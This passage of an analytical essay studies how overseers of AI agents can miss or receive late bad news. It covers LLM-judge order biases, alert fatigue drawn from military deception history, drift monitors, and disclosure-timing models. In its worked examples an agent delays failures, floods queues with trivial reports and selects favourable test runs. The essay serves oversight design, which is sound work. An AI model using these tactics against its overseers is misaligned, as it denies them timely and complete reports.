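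Earlier verdicts can also influence a judge. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production, either in a fresh conversation or after a series of mostly positive or mostly negative verdicts. Across 84,088 calls, answers shifted toward the prevailing earlier verdict by about five percentage points on average, and about twice as much on items the model was unsure of. Negative histories had more influence than positive ones. The estimate is uncertain because about 7% of the answers were unreadable, and the least favourable assumption about them would remove most of the effect.

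Temkit also reports that the mix of earlier verdicts mattered, but not their position. Five one-sided verdicts had the same effect whether they came at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end or spread throughout it. Five turns of history also had as much effect as fifty, so a longer run of easy approvals would probably not soften a judge any further.

Studies of the order of answers, rather than evidence, are also mixed. The judge models in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared pairs of responses and kept their verdict in only 64.8% of cases when the responses were swapped. But *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small or undetectable effects. Reversing the options in an opening question made a detectable difference in five of 60 comparisons, by 8.5 percentage points at most. GPT-5-mini was the main exception, with a shift of 23.3 points in one type of question. An overseer has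 to measure order effects in the judge it uses, on the kind of evidence that judge will see.

### Reading the file again in a new order

Heuer observed that analysts might find a different explanation if they looked at all the evidence afresh, but that they rarely have the time or interest to do so. Automated judges can do such a review quickly. Bounite and Iklassov showed judges each file in three random orders and accepted a decision only if all three agreed. The rate at which two separate evaluations of the same action contradicted each other fell from 3–47%, depending on the judge, to 0–2%.

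This required three calls instead of one and left many cases undecided. The three most stable judges abstained on 5% to 11% of the actions, few enough to pass to a person, but the other four abstained on 38% to 65%. Sorting every file into one standard order takes fewer calls and stops the agent from choosing the order. However, it builds in whatever bias that order produces and doesn't show when a different order would have changed the decision.

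*Rehearse* (2026) used a similar rule to compare pairs of proposed experiments. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and its verdict counted only if it was the same both times. This cut the variation between runs from 5.1 to 1.7 points but again led to abstentions.

Longer files need a more careful choice of orders. A common method is rotation, which moves the first item to the end and repeats until every item has been first. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) warns against relying on it. In a file of ten reports, a report that starts just before another also comes before it in nine of the ten rotations. Reading the file once forwards and once backwards puts every pair in both orders equally often, but reports in the middle stay there.

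The second reading also needs a reader who has not yet seen the evidence. In the belief-adjustment example, a manager who reads the favourable item first ends at 0.32. If the same manager then rereads the items in reverse order, that belief falls to 0.13 and rises to 0.65, so the second reading replaces one recency effect with another. Two people who each start from 0.5 and read in opposite orders end at 0.32 and 0.68. Their disagreement shows that order affects the result, and their average here matches the Bayesian answer. For language models, Temkit similarly recommends a new conversation for each item.

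Some sequences carry meaning that shuffling must not destroy. A test that fails and then passes after a repair is good news, while a test that passes and then fails is not. Bounite and Iklassov limit their method to collections whose order doesn't matter and exclude conversation turns. An overseer can shuffle reports before a reader sees them if each one includes its event time and knowledge time, so the reader can still reconstruct what happened.

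Re-reading only helps with evidence that has already arrived. If the manager's file on Wednesday contains 99 passing tests and the agent is still withholding the failure, every reader will approve the release, whatever order they read the results in, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring.

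## Gradual change and repeated false alarms

Evidence that reaches an overseer in full and on time can still go unnoticed. It may build up too slowly to stand out, or look like many earlier reports that turned out to be false alarms. Military history has well-known examples of both.

### The escape from Brest

In February 1942 Hitler wanted three large warships brought back to Germany from the French port of Brest. The shortest route ran up the English Channel, past Britain's coastal radar. The Germans could jam the radar, but sudden heavy jamming would have warned the British. Byford, in *Executive Fuller!*, writes that the Luftwaffe's director of communications, General Martini, therefore gradually increased the length and strength of the jamming over two weeks. British operators got used to it, and officers who voiced suspicion became known as "scaremongers". The ships left on the night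 of 11 February, passed Dover around noon the next day and reached Germany on the 13th.

Accounts of the build-up differ. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* says it lasted three days. *Coastal Warfare*, a chapter of the official British naval history, mentions no steady increase. It records that the Germans had jammed the radar intermittently for some weeks, so when jamming began at about 9.20 on the morning of the escape, nobody considered it very significant until it became continuous an hour later. If that is right, the British had grown used to intermittent jamming, which is closer to a series of false alarms than to a slow rise.

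Ships steaming at 27 knots covered about 27 nautical miles in the lost hour. The British had other misfortunes too. Night air patrols had missed the ships, partly because aircraft radar sets failed, and the fighter pilots who finally saw them at 10.42 made no report until they had landed.

The jamming only added noise to radar screens, so it involved no false statement. The Germans also lied about where the ships were going. They carried tropical helmets on board, had French dockers load oil barrels marked for use in the tropics, and spread rumours that the ships were bound for the South Atlantic. These lies didn't fool the Admiralty, which by 3 February had told the commands concerned that the ships would most probably come up the Channel, although it expected them to pass Dover in the dark. A check for false statements would have caught the helmets and barrels but missed the jamming.

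### The raid on Peenemünde

On the night of 17 August 1943, nearly 600 British bombers set out for Peenemünde, the German rocket research centre on the Baltic coast. Small groups of fast Mosquito bombers had repeatedly raided Berlin, so the Germans had reason to take aircraft approaching from the north for another attack on the capital. Eight Mosquitoes flew to Berlin again that night and dropped the kind of flares that usually marked the target for a heavy raid. German night fighters gathered over the city while the main force bombed Peenemünde. The fighters discovered their mistake in time to catch the last wave of bombers, and shot down 28 in about fifteen minutes.

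The earlier raids on Berlin were real, so reports of them were true. The flares on the final night imitated a signal whose meaning the Germans had learned, and this time that meaning was false, though nobody had stated it. The British did tell one outright falsehood, but to their own aircrews, who heard at their briefing that Peenemünde was developing radar.

Repetition led the defenders at Brest to ignore a signal, while it led those at Berlin to respond at once in the wrong place. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) uses a definition of deception that covers such cases, since it includes feeding "true but tailored information" to an opponent's intelligence service.

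### The 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Egyptian troops had often exercised near the Suez Canal, and that spring Israel had responded to one build-up with an expensive mobilisation, but no attack came. When Egyptian forces massed again in early October, Israeli intelligence attributed the build-up to annual exercises, according to The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*.

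Israeli leaders also received warnings from abroad. Brookings' *Enigma* describes secret meetings in May and August at which King Hussein of Jordan told them that the situation in the region could not last, but did not sound an alarm. He returned on 25 September with a more serious warning.

Israel's defence depended on reservists, who needed time to reach their units. An official history by the U.S. Department of Defense says that Prime Minister Golda Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, expected at least two days' notice of an attack because the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, had repeatedly assured them of it. They got ten hours' notice. Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War* says that a warning from Ashraf Marwan, Israel's best source in Egypt, reached Israel at 4 a.m. on the day of the attack. Mobilisation began about five hours later, and the first reservists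 were just arriving at their bases when the fighting started.

Historians dispute whether Egypt meant the spring build-up as a false alarm. President Anwar Sadat later described it as part of a deception plan. Another reading is that he was seriously preparing to attack and postponed the war, which would make the false alarm a by-product of indecision or diplomacy. Either way, the Israelis paid for a mobilisation and saw no war.

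It is also unclear how much the false alarms explain. The day before the attack, five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria in Israeli military intelligence thought war was certain or highly likely, so the people most exposed to the repeated exercises had not stopped paying attention. But none of the political and military leaders they served knew their opinion, and Zeira refused to activate an emergency system that Israel had installed behind Egyptian lines. The false alarms may have mattered more to the leaders, who had to weigh the cost of another mobilisation, than to the analysts.

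Readiness can decline because it interferes with other work, even when nobody doubts the warning. Before the escape from Brest, the British put 300 bombers on two hours' notice, suspending major raids on Germany to do so. After four days the acting head of Bomber Command, Jack Baldwin, wanted them back. The Admiralty insisted that the ships were about to sail. Byford writes that Baldwin withdrew 200 of the bombers anyway, relaxed the notice for the rest to four hours, and told neither the navy nor the Air Ministry. When the alarm came on 12 February, the first bombers needed three hours to get ready.

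### Whaley's 232 engagements

Barton Whaley, a scholar of military deception, compiled data on 232 engagements fought between 1914 and 1973. The attacker achieved surprise in 92% of the cases with earlier false alerts and in 67% of those without. In 23 cases the attacker combined false alerts with deception, and all 23 ended in surprise.

The data include only attacks that took place, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem that false alarms make people easier to surprise. An attacker who has lost the advantage of surprise may call off the attack, which is then not counted. Attackers who tend to do this also cause false alerts, because each cancellation looks to the defender like a false alarm. The invented figures below show how this could produce Whaley's percentages even if false alerts had no effect on the defender.

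| | Earlier false alerts | No earlier false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks planned | 100 | 100 |
| Attacks that would achieve surprise | 60 | 60 |
| Attacks called off after losing surprise | 35 | 10 |
| Attacks that take place | 65 | 90 |
| Share of these that achieve surprise | 92% | 67% |

Surprise is equally likely in both columns at the planning stage. The gap appears only because cautious attackers, who cause more false alerts, also call off more of the attacks that would have failed to achieve surprise. The example shows that Whaley's gap alone isn't enough to establish that false alarms reduce attention. It doesn't prove that his gap came from cancelled attacks, because nobody knows how many real attacks followed this pattern.

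The perfect record of 23 out of 23 is also weaker evidence than it looks. If deception added nothing to the effect of the false alerts and the true rate of surprise were 92%, 23 independent cases would all end in surprise about 15% of the time. Whaley also used a convenience sample, so its percentages can't be taken as rates for warfare in general.

Attackers rarely planned the false alerts in these cases, so the data are a poor guide to how well a deceiver can use false alarms. The cases still matter to anyone who depends on warnings, because ordinary delays and changes of plan can produce the same series of alarms as a deliberate scheme.

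### A queue of minor reports

Reports can overwhelm an overseer even when none of them is a false alarm. Suppose the manager in the payroll example can read ten reports a day, in order of arrival, and the agent sends 40 on Monday. The first 39 describe real but trivial problems, such as misaligned columns, and the last describes the fault that exposes customers' records. The manager reads 30 reports by Wednesday, approves the release that day, and reads about the fault on Thursday.

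The result is the same as if the agent had waited until Thursday to report the fault, yet the disclosure lag is almost zero. A monitor that measures only the lag would not detect the problem, so the overseer also needs to record when someone read each report. Reading the most serious reports first would solve the problem, provided that someone other than the agent decides which ones are serious. Random inspection of ten of the 40 reports would give the manager a one in four chance of seeing the fault on Monday.

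A cautious agent with no bad intentions would fill the queue just as quickly if it reported everything it noticed. An overseer who wants prompt reports of serious faults may therefore have to ask for the trivial ones in a daily summary.

False alarms are a second problem because they lead people to expect nothing from the next report. In *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note on public warnings, Mackie (2023) reports that hazard warnings with a high false-alarm ratio become less effective over time at prompting people to act. After a single false alarm, people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the false alarm happened. The note is about the public rather than professional reviewers, so it supports the general pattern but doesn't show how quickly a reviewer's attention would decline.

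Paying less attention to an unreliable alarm can be reasonable, but people can easily take it too far. Suppose checking an alarm costs $100 in staff time and missing a real fault costs $100,000. Checking is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 1,000 is real. Even if one in 100 were real, ten times the break-even rate, 50 alarms in a row would all be false about 60% of the time. Yet a reviewer who has just seen such a run may feel sure that the alarms are worthless.

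Mackie's finding suggests explaining each false alarm, but it matters who supplies the explanation. Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, describe how Iraq answered evidence of weapons violations in the 1990s with plausible but unlikely explanations, which over time made other countries less interested in pursuing the evidence. In Germany in the 1920s, the Allied inspectors who were supposed to enforce the Treaty of Versailles accepted similar explanations. One of them, a British naval officer, told his German counterpart that not a word of what he had said was true, and thanked him for putting it so cleverly that the inspectors could believe it. When an agent explains away an alarm it triggered, the overseer should check the explanation against the test record before closing the case.

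Automated monitors don't get tired, though the number of reports they can review still depends on the computing budget. Temkit found a bias from earlier verdicts, but it did not grow as the number of verdicts increased, unlike the gradual loss of attention that Mackie describes in people.

### Comparing with a fixed baseline

A slow change is easier to see by comparing each day with a fixed starting point than with the day before. Suppose the delay between an agent learning bad news and reporting it initially averages 60 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes from day to day. After 20 working days, the average delay begins to grow by three minutes a day.

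One monitor compares each day's lag with the previous day's. The difference between two ordinary days has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14 minutes, so an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when the lag jumps by 42 minutes. A drift of three minutes a day raises the expected frequency of alarms only from about one day in 740 to one in 380, which nobody would notice.

Another monitor compares each day's lag with the average for the first 20 days. Averaging removes most of the noise from the baseline, so the standard deviation of the difference is only √(10² + 10²/20), or about 10.2 minutes. The same rule therefore triggers an alarm at 31 minutes, and the drift passes that level on its eleventh day.

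| Day of drift | Average lag | Change from the day before | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 minutes | +3 | +3 |
| 10 | 90 minutes | +3 | +30 |
| 11 | 93 minutes | +3 | +33 |
| 20 | 120 minutes | +3 | +60 |
| 60 | 240 minutes | +3 | +180 |

By day 60 the agent takes four hours to report bad news, but that is still only three minutes longer than the day before. Comparing it with the average of the previous five days does little better, because that average rises at the same rate and stays just nine minutes lower.

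Bruce describes how American intelligence exposed two Soviet command bunkers deep underground near Moscow, at Chekov and Sharapovo, which the Soviet Union had disguised as research facilities. In the early 1980s an Air Force group looked for anomalies and changes across ten years of satellite and aerial images, and worked out what the sites were for. The group could do this only because someone had kept the old images. An overseer likewise has to keep the early records of an agent's reporting, even if they look unremarkable at the time.

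If the agent was already delaying bad news while the overseer collected the baseline, the monitor will treat that delay as normal. Comparing how long the agent took to report bad news and good news over the same period can reveal this. The comparison also helps identify innocent delays, because a longer set of tests or a slower server should delay both kinds of news, while a deliberate delay would mainly affect bad news.

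Work changes, so overseers will sometimes need a new baseline. But if they set one after every alarm, each rise of half an hour becomes the new normal and the drift continues in larger steps. Keeping the original baseline alongside the new one prevents this. Somebody also has to act on the alarm. By Byford's account, some officers at Brest noticed that the jamming was heavier than usual, but their colleagues didn't listen.

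## Why a discloser waits, and what timestamps change

An agent whose bad news keeps arriving later than its good news may gain something by waiting. Since about 1980, economists have studied when waiting benefits the discloser, mostly in companies that report to investors. In their models, a *sender* holds *hard evidence*, which it can withhold but not fake, and wants a *receiver* to think well of something, such as a product, a company's shares or, in the payroll example, a release. The models predict what an idealised sender would do and are not evidence of how any AI agent behaves.

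### When silence gives the sender away

In the simplest model, the sender discloses everything, however bad. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with a seller of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the buyer knows that the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can stay silent or be vague but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If the seller says there are at least six, the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

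Economists call this *unravelling*, because the advantage of silence disappears step by step. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, describes students whose grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the others have an average of 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 would do better to reveal theirs. The average of the silent students then falls to 2.45, and everyone above that reveals theirs too. This continues until only a student with the lowest possible grade has nothing to gain from revealing it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for salespeople, whose customers assume that any information a salesperson withholds is unfavourable.

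A manager who knows that the agent finished a test on Monday, and has heard nothing by Tuesday, should likewise assume that the test failed. The agent would then gain nothing by withholding the result. If unravelling always worked, an overseer would only need to prevent falsification, since agents would disclose their results voluntarily. Grossman draws a similar conclusion about sellers, arguing that a law against lying would be enough to make them disclose fully.

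The argument depends on the receiver being able to check what the sender discloses. Grossman treats a seller's claim as equivalent to silence if the seller won't guarantee it. By the same standard, an overseer should give no weight to an agent's remark that the tests look fine unless the agent also provides the test record.

Disclosure must also be free. Smith describes later models in which disclosing has a fixed cost. If the evidence is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and disclosing it costs *c*, the sender withholds every value below 2*c*. At a cost of 0.1, the sender hides the worst 20% of results, even though everyone knows it has evidence. For an agent, the cost could be an interruption to its task each time it files a report, so making reports less disruptive to file would reduce withholding.

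### When there may be nothing to report

Silence is also safer when the receiver can't tell whether the sender has any evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. In Dye's model, investors don't know whether the manager has learned anything, and a manager who knows nothing can't prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore pass for one with no news by staying silent. Smith suggests that drug trials fit this model well, because their results are verifiable but reach the company at times that outsiders don't know.

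Suppose that the evidence, if the sender has it, shows a value equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 (terrible) and 1 (excellent). The sender has the evidence with probability p, discloses it if the value is above a threshold x*, and otherwise stays silent. Silence then has two possible explanations:

- The sender has no evidence. This has probability 1 − p, and the average value in such cases is 1/2.
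- The sender has evidence below the threshold. This has probability px*, and the average value is x*/2.

The average value across all silent cases is

[(1 − p)/2 + p(x*)²/2] / [1 − p + px*]

A sender whose evidence is exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing it and staying silent, so this average has to equal x*. Multiplying out gives

p(x*)² + 2(1 − p)x* − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

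x* = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] / p

| Probability that the sender has evidence | Sender withholds values below | How often the sender is silent | Share of silences that hide evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When the probability is 0.5, a sender can hide the worst 41% of results because most silences hide nothing. At 0.99 it can hide only the worst 9%, because nine out of ten silences hide a result and the receiver treats silence as a likely sign of concealment. As the probability approaches 1, the threshold approaches 0 and unravelling returns.

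Recording what an agent knew reduces what it can withhold to its advantage, even if the record doesn't include the result itself. If the record shows only that a test finished on Monday, the manager's estimate of the probability that the agent has something to report may rise from 0.5 to 0.99. This works only if the agent can't alter the record, and ensuring that is a separate engineering problem.

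An incomplete record can make other evidence easier to hide. The agent may learn of a fault from a customer's email that no log captures. If the manager sees an empty log and concludes there is only a 10% chance the agent knows anything, the threshold for that evidence rises to 0.49.

### Evidence that goes out of date

The sender in these models discloses either immediately or never. To delay deliberately, it would need a further reason, such as evidence that becomes less damaging with age. In *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, Kolb and Zhou (2026) study evidence about a condition that changes over time, and ask how a sender's behaviour depends on whether the evidence is reliably dated.

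The payroll system's backups can illustrate their model. Suppose the backup process switches at random between working and failing, at a rate of 0.1 a day in each direction, so each spell lasts ten days on average. Neither the manager nor the agent can see directly whether it is working. At a random time, the agent privately gets the result of a single check, which it can pass on at any later time or never. The agent wants the manager to be as confident in the backups as possible at every moment, though it gives less weight to the distant future. The manager knows all this and updates by Bayes' rule.

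A check shows only whether the backups were working at the time, so its result becomes less informative as it ages. If the result is *a* days old, the probability that the backups are working now is

- 0.5 + 0.5e^(−0.2a) after a good result
- 0.5 − 0.5e^(−0.2a) after a bad result

The 0.2 is the sum of the two switching rates, and 0.5 is the probability the manager would assign without any evidence.

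| Age of the result | Belief after a good result | Belief after a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 days | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 10 days | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 20 days | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Good evidence therefore becomes less valuable to the sender as it ages, and bad evidence becomes less damaging. Kolb and Zhou compare a setting where the receiver sees both the evidence and the knowledge time with one where the receiver sees only the evidence. In each setting, they look for an *equilibrium*, where the sender does the best it can given how the receiver interprets its actions, and that interpretation is correct.

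### With timestamps

With timestamps there is only one equilibrium. The sender discloses good evidence immediately and bad evidence after a delay.

When results carry timestamps, the agent gains nothing by delaying a good one. On day ten the result is worth 0.57 to the agent whether the manager received it ten days ago or just now, because the timestamp shows its age. By waiting, the agent only loses the higher belief the manager would have held in the meantime.

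A bad result, by contrast, would cut the manager's belief to 0 if the agent disclosed it immediately, but disclosing it does less damage each day. Meanwhile, the manager grows more suspicious of the agent's silence, knowing that the agent would have reported a good result immediately. The agent waits until disclosing the bad result leaves the manager at least as confident as staying silent would.

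The length of the wait depends on how soon the manager expects the agent to have a result. Suppose the manager starts with a belief of 0.5 and the check takes ten days on average to arrive. Kolb and Zhou's equations then imply that the agent will hold a bad result for 8.8 days and release it when both disclosure and silence would leave the manager at 0.41. If checks arrive sooner, the wait is shorter:

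| Average time until the agent has a result | How long it holds a bad result | Manager's belief at disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 8.8 days | 0.41 |
| 2 days | 3.9 days | 0.27 |
| 1 day | 2.5 days | 0.20 |

This is Dye's effect spread over time. The more likely it is that the agent has evidence, the worse its silence looks and the sooner it discloses a bad result. More frequent checks therefore shorten the delay but don't remove it, since disclosing a new bad result always does more damage than staying silent.

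The agent eventually discloses bad news because doing so ends the manager's suspicion. There is only one check, so once the manager knows the result, further silence is not evidence about the backups. The manager's belief then rises back towards 0.5 as the failure gets older.

With timestamps, the agent therefore discloses good news sooner but still strategically delays bad news. Timestamps even help an agent that has bad news, because it can prove that the failure is old. In the ten-day case, a manager who has to rely on the backups on day five and has heard nothing would put the chance that they are working at 0.43, while an agent whose check had failed that morning would know that the chance was close to 0.

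But the timestamps also expose the delay once the evidence arrives. Every bad result would reach the manager 8.8 days late and every good one immediately, and that kind of difference distinguishes deliberate delay from slow queues. The manager in the model cares only about the backups and never penalizes the agent for the lag. A real overseer could withdraw the agent's authority after seeing the pattern, and a far-sighted agent would take that into account.

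Kolb and Zhou also prove that a receiver who correctly anticipates the sender's strategy has the same average belief whatever that strategy is. In the backup example, the average is always 0.5. The delay makes the manager too optimistic when the agent is hiding a failure and too pessimistic when the agent has nothing to report, but these errors cancel out on average. The manager still makes worse decisions because the two cases look alike.

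### Without timestamps

When the receiver can't see how old the evidence is, an agent may delay disclosing even good news. If the manager assumes every good result is fresh, a ten-day-old one raises the manager's belief to 1, although it warrants only 0.57. The agent may then prefer to save a good result for later, when it will have the same effect as a fresh one.

Whether the agent benefits from saving a good result depends on how confident the manager already is. Consider a short delay of *d* days. For each day the agent waits, it forgoes the difference between full confidence and the manager's present belief, so at a starting belief of 0.9 it loses 0.1*d*. The result then seems *d* days fresher from the time it is disclosed. If the agent discounts the future at a rate of 0.1 a day, this advantage is worth 0.1*d* / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 0.33*d*, which is more than the agent loses by waiting.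 At a starting belief of 0.5 it would lose 0.5*d* and do better to disclose immediately. The agent therefore has reason to hold back good news only if the manager already trusts its system, with a starting belief above 0.67.

A rational manager will anticipate this and stop treating good results as fresh. Kolb and Zhou work out what happens next for a condition that never recovers once it has broken down, and they show that the same pattern can hold if recovery is possible but rare. When the receiver starts out confident enough, the sender goes through three phases:

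- *Stockpiling*: it discloses nothing.
- *Purging*: it releases any good evidence it holds at a random moment, with a chance that eventually climbs steeply.
- *Transparency*: it discloses good evidence as soon as it has it.

If the breakdown rate and the discount rate are both 0.1 a day, the agent goes through all three phases when the starting belief is above 0.75. Between 0.5 and 0.75 it starts with purging, and at 0.5 or below it is transparent from the start. The random releases also prevent the agent from passing off an old result as new, which it could do by waiting slightly longer if the manager expected it to hand over any saved result on a particular day.

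Without timestamps, a sender can delay bad evidence much longer, because it can't show that the evidence is old. The manager has to average over all the ages the evidence might have, so disclosing it always lowers the manager's belief at first. The only benefit is that the suspicion later ends, and an impatient sender gives that little weight. Kolb and Zhou prove that, if good evidence comes out immediately and the sender ignores the evidence's age when deciding what to do, then for any given length of time, a sufficiently impatient sender will withhold bad evidence at least that long.

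Some of these senders then disclose in bursts, holding any bad evidence until the next of a set of regular dates. By then it is old enough, on average, to do them less harm. Since each sender in the model has only one piece of evidence, an overseer would see bursts only by looking at many agents together. Honest agents that send weekly summaries would produce the same pattern.

An impatient sender may also never disclose bad evidence if the receiver assumes that any bad evidence that turns up unexpectedly is fresh. An overseer who assumes the worst about undated bad reports may therefore receive fewer of them.

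| | With timestamps | Without timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | Immediate | Immediate, or saved up if the receiver starts out confident |
| Bad evidence | Disclosed after a limited delay | Possibly delayed much longer, released in bursts or never disclosed |
| Effect of the sender's patience | None | Can change whether and when it discloses |

The limited delay in the table applies only if the bad condition can recover. If it can't, bad evidence stays just as damaging as it ages, so the sender never discloses it under either arrangement.

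### Waiting for other news

A sender may also wait because someone else is about to report. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* presents a model by Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer in which a company has private information and the public will later receive related news. The company can disclose before or after that news but can't take a disclosure back, so waiting has option value.

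Suppose, in a two-day example, that the agent has a test result. Disclosing it would settle the manager's belief in a release at 0.45, while staying silent today leaves the belief at 0.40. Tomorrow another team will publish findings. If the agent has stayed silent, those findings are equally likely to raise the belief to 0.60 or lower it to 0.20.

If the agent discloses today, the manager's belief is 0.45 on both days, for a total of 0.90. If it waits, the belief is 0.40 today. Tomorrow, the agent can stay silent if the news is good, which leaves the belief at 0.60, or disclose if the news is bad, which makes it 0.45. Tomorrow's average is 0.525, so the total is 0.925. The agent therefore does better by withholding a result that would have raised the manager's belief immediately.

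Acharya and co-authors find that this can produce a blackout before the public news, during which companies disclose nothing voluntarily. Sufficiently bad public news can then trigger an immediate disclosure, because staying silent is now worse for the company than revealing the truth. This fits studies they cite, in which companies in the same industry issue earnings warnings close together, and sooner when the market is doing poorly. Good news doesn't cluster in this way. The fact that a poor market gives many companies bad results at once wouldn't alone explain this difference, because good news would then cluster in a strong market.

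An agent that reports bad news shortly after another team raises an alarm may have had the evidence for a week and disclosed it only because the alarm had already damaged the manager's confidence. The report's knowledge time (when the agent got the evidence) would show an overseer whether the agent reported it promptly.

Investors can also interpret a later disclosure more favourably than an earlier one, as they do in equilibrium in *Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014). The paper models a manager who may learn several pieces of information over time and cares about the share price in two periods. The time when the manager learns something is unrelated to the company's value, so the difference must come from what investors infer about other information the manager may be withholding.

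This is consistent with the calculation about Garbo, which concerned the source's loyalty and not the value of what the source was reporting on. After a late report, an overseer can reasonably think better of the release and worse of the agent that sent the report. But if the agent cares only about the manager's opinion of the release, it has a reason to wait.

### How well the models fit an AI agent

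Kolb and Zhou's results depend on a condition that changes, such as whether a server is overloaded, a backup process is working or a supplier's service is available. An agent that monitors one of these could benefit from waiting until a bad result is old before reporting it. The payroll fault fits less well because it stays in the software until somebody repairs it. The model predicts that an agent would never report such a fault, so it doesn't explain the report on Thursday. A deadline would explain it better, since the approval on Wednesday ends the agent's reason to stay silent.

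The fit is worst for an agent's own past conduct. If the agent deleted a customer's file last week, that will still be true next month. Kolb and Zhou note that when the condition is constant, the sender discloses good evidence immediately and never discloses bad evidence, with or without timestamps. Timestamping evidence of the agent's misconduct would therefore not be enough to make the agent disclose it. The overseer would need a record that shows the deletion whether or not the agent reports it.

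Unlike the sender in the backup example, agents also produce evidence continually. Suppose a sound program passes an unreliable test 90% of the time and a faulty one passes it 30% of the time. A pass on a single run then triples the odds that the program is sound. But if the agent ran the test ten times and chose which result to send, a faulty program would have produced at least one pass 97% of the time. The pass that the manager sees then raises the odds by only about 3%, even though it is genuine and correctly dated. If a record shows all ten runs took place, unravelling works again, because the manager can assume that the nine missing results were failures.

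Disclosure can become more selective when evidence passes through several people or systems. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models a chain of decision-makers, each of whom observes something, may receive evidence from a predecessor and chooses what to pass on. As messages become more likely to get through, the decision-makers become more selective, and in the limit they disclose only the most favourable evidence. AI agents that hand work to one another might form such a chain, in which case making their communication more reliable would not by itself make their reports more complete.

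An agent with many pieces of evidence also has less reason to eventually disclose bad news. The agent in the backup example disclosed its bad result because doing so ended the manager's suspicion. If an agent runs a new check every day, disclosing one bad result won't end the suspicion, since the manager will soon expect another result. Kolb and Zhou show that senders may still save up good evidence when there are several pieces without timestamps. They conjecture that bad evidence with timestamps would still come out eventually if the number of pieces is limited or new ones become rare enough. Neither condition fits an agent that runs tests indefinitely.

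All these predictions also depend on the receiver drawing the right conclusion from silence. In Dye's model, if the manager always values silence at 0.5, the average over all possible results, the agent can hide everything below 0.5, even when the agent is certain to have evidence. A log showing that a test finished helps only if someone notices that the test's result is missing. An automated check could flag missing results even if the manager is busy.

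The assumption about the sender's motive may be just as important. Smith notes that company managers often do disclose bad news, and cites research finding that voluntary disclosure models couldn't explain how often they forecast it. Managers may want a reputation for openness or fear a lawsuit if they stay silent, and the basic models include neither motive. An agent might report failures promptly because its developers trained it to, even where a sender who cared only about the manager's confidence would wait.

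## Disclosure timed around a decision

A known decision date makes silence less risky for an agent, because it knows how long it has to stay silent. Suppose that in the payroll example another tester has a 10% chance each day of finding the fault. The agent then has an 81% chance of keeping the fault hidden until the approval if it is two days away, but only a 12% chance if it is 20 days away. When the manager can't reverse the approval, the agent also keeps what it gained, whatever the manager learns on Thursday.

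The direction of the agent's bias matters too. In *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016) study a principal who decides when to act on the advice of a better-informed agent. They find that an agent who favours a late decision often reveals everything it knows. When such an agent recommends acting, the principal has good reason to believe it, because the agent would rather have waited. An agent keen to release on schedule has the opposite bias, so its advice to go ahead is less convincing.

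### Confidence and scrutiny

In the disclosure models discussed so far, the receiver can judge evidence as soon as it arrives, but in practice checking it often takes time. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models a sender who wants to look good at a deadline and chooses when the receiver can start checking. The sender can release the evidence early to signal confidence, or release it late to leave less time for anyone to find a problem.

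Suppose an agent is repairing the payroll software, and the manager will decide on day 10 whether to use the repair. The agent finishes at a random time, after ten days on average, and only the agent knows whether the repair is sound. The manager initially thinks there is a 0.5 probability that it is. Reviewers examine the repair once the agent hands it over. They never find a flaw in a sound repair, and they find the flaw in a bad one at a rate of 0.2 a day, or an 18% chance in any one day. The agent wants the manager to be as confident as possible in the repair on day 10.

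An agent with a sound repair hands it over immediately, since it gains from both the show of confidence and the review. If agents with flawed repairs did the same, the date would tell the manager nothing, and each of them would do better to wait and avoid the review. In equilibrium they sometimes wait, just often enough that an early handover earns exactly the extra trust needed to offset the extra risk of exposure. The model's equations give these figures:

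| Day of handover | Manager's belief at handover | Chance that reviewers find a flaw by day 10, if there is one | Belief on day 10 if they find none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 75% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 63% | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 45% | 0.62 |
| 9 | 0.37 | 18% | 0.41 |
| Not by day 10 | 0.34 | – | 0.34 |

No agent hands over a flawed repair before about day 4.6, because even complete trust wouldn't make up for the long review. After that, an agent with a flawed repair can expect an average belief of 0.34 on day 10 whatever it does. Agents hand over 63% of sound repairs by the deadline but only 28% of flawed ones. Agents with flawed repairs wait longer and hand over fewer of them when reviewing is faster. They also wait longer when the manager initially trusts them more, because they have more to lose from exposure.

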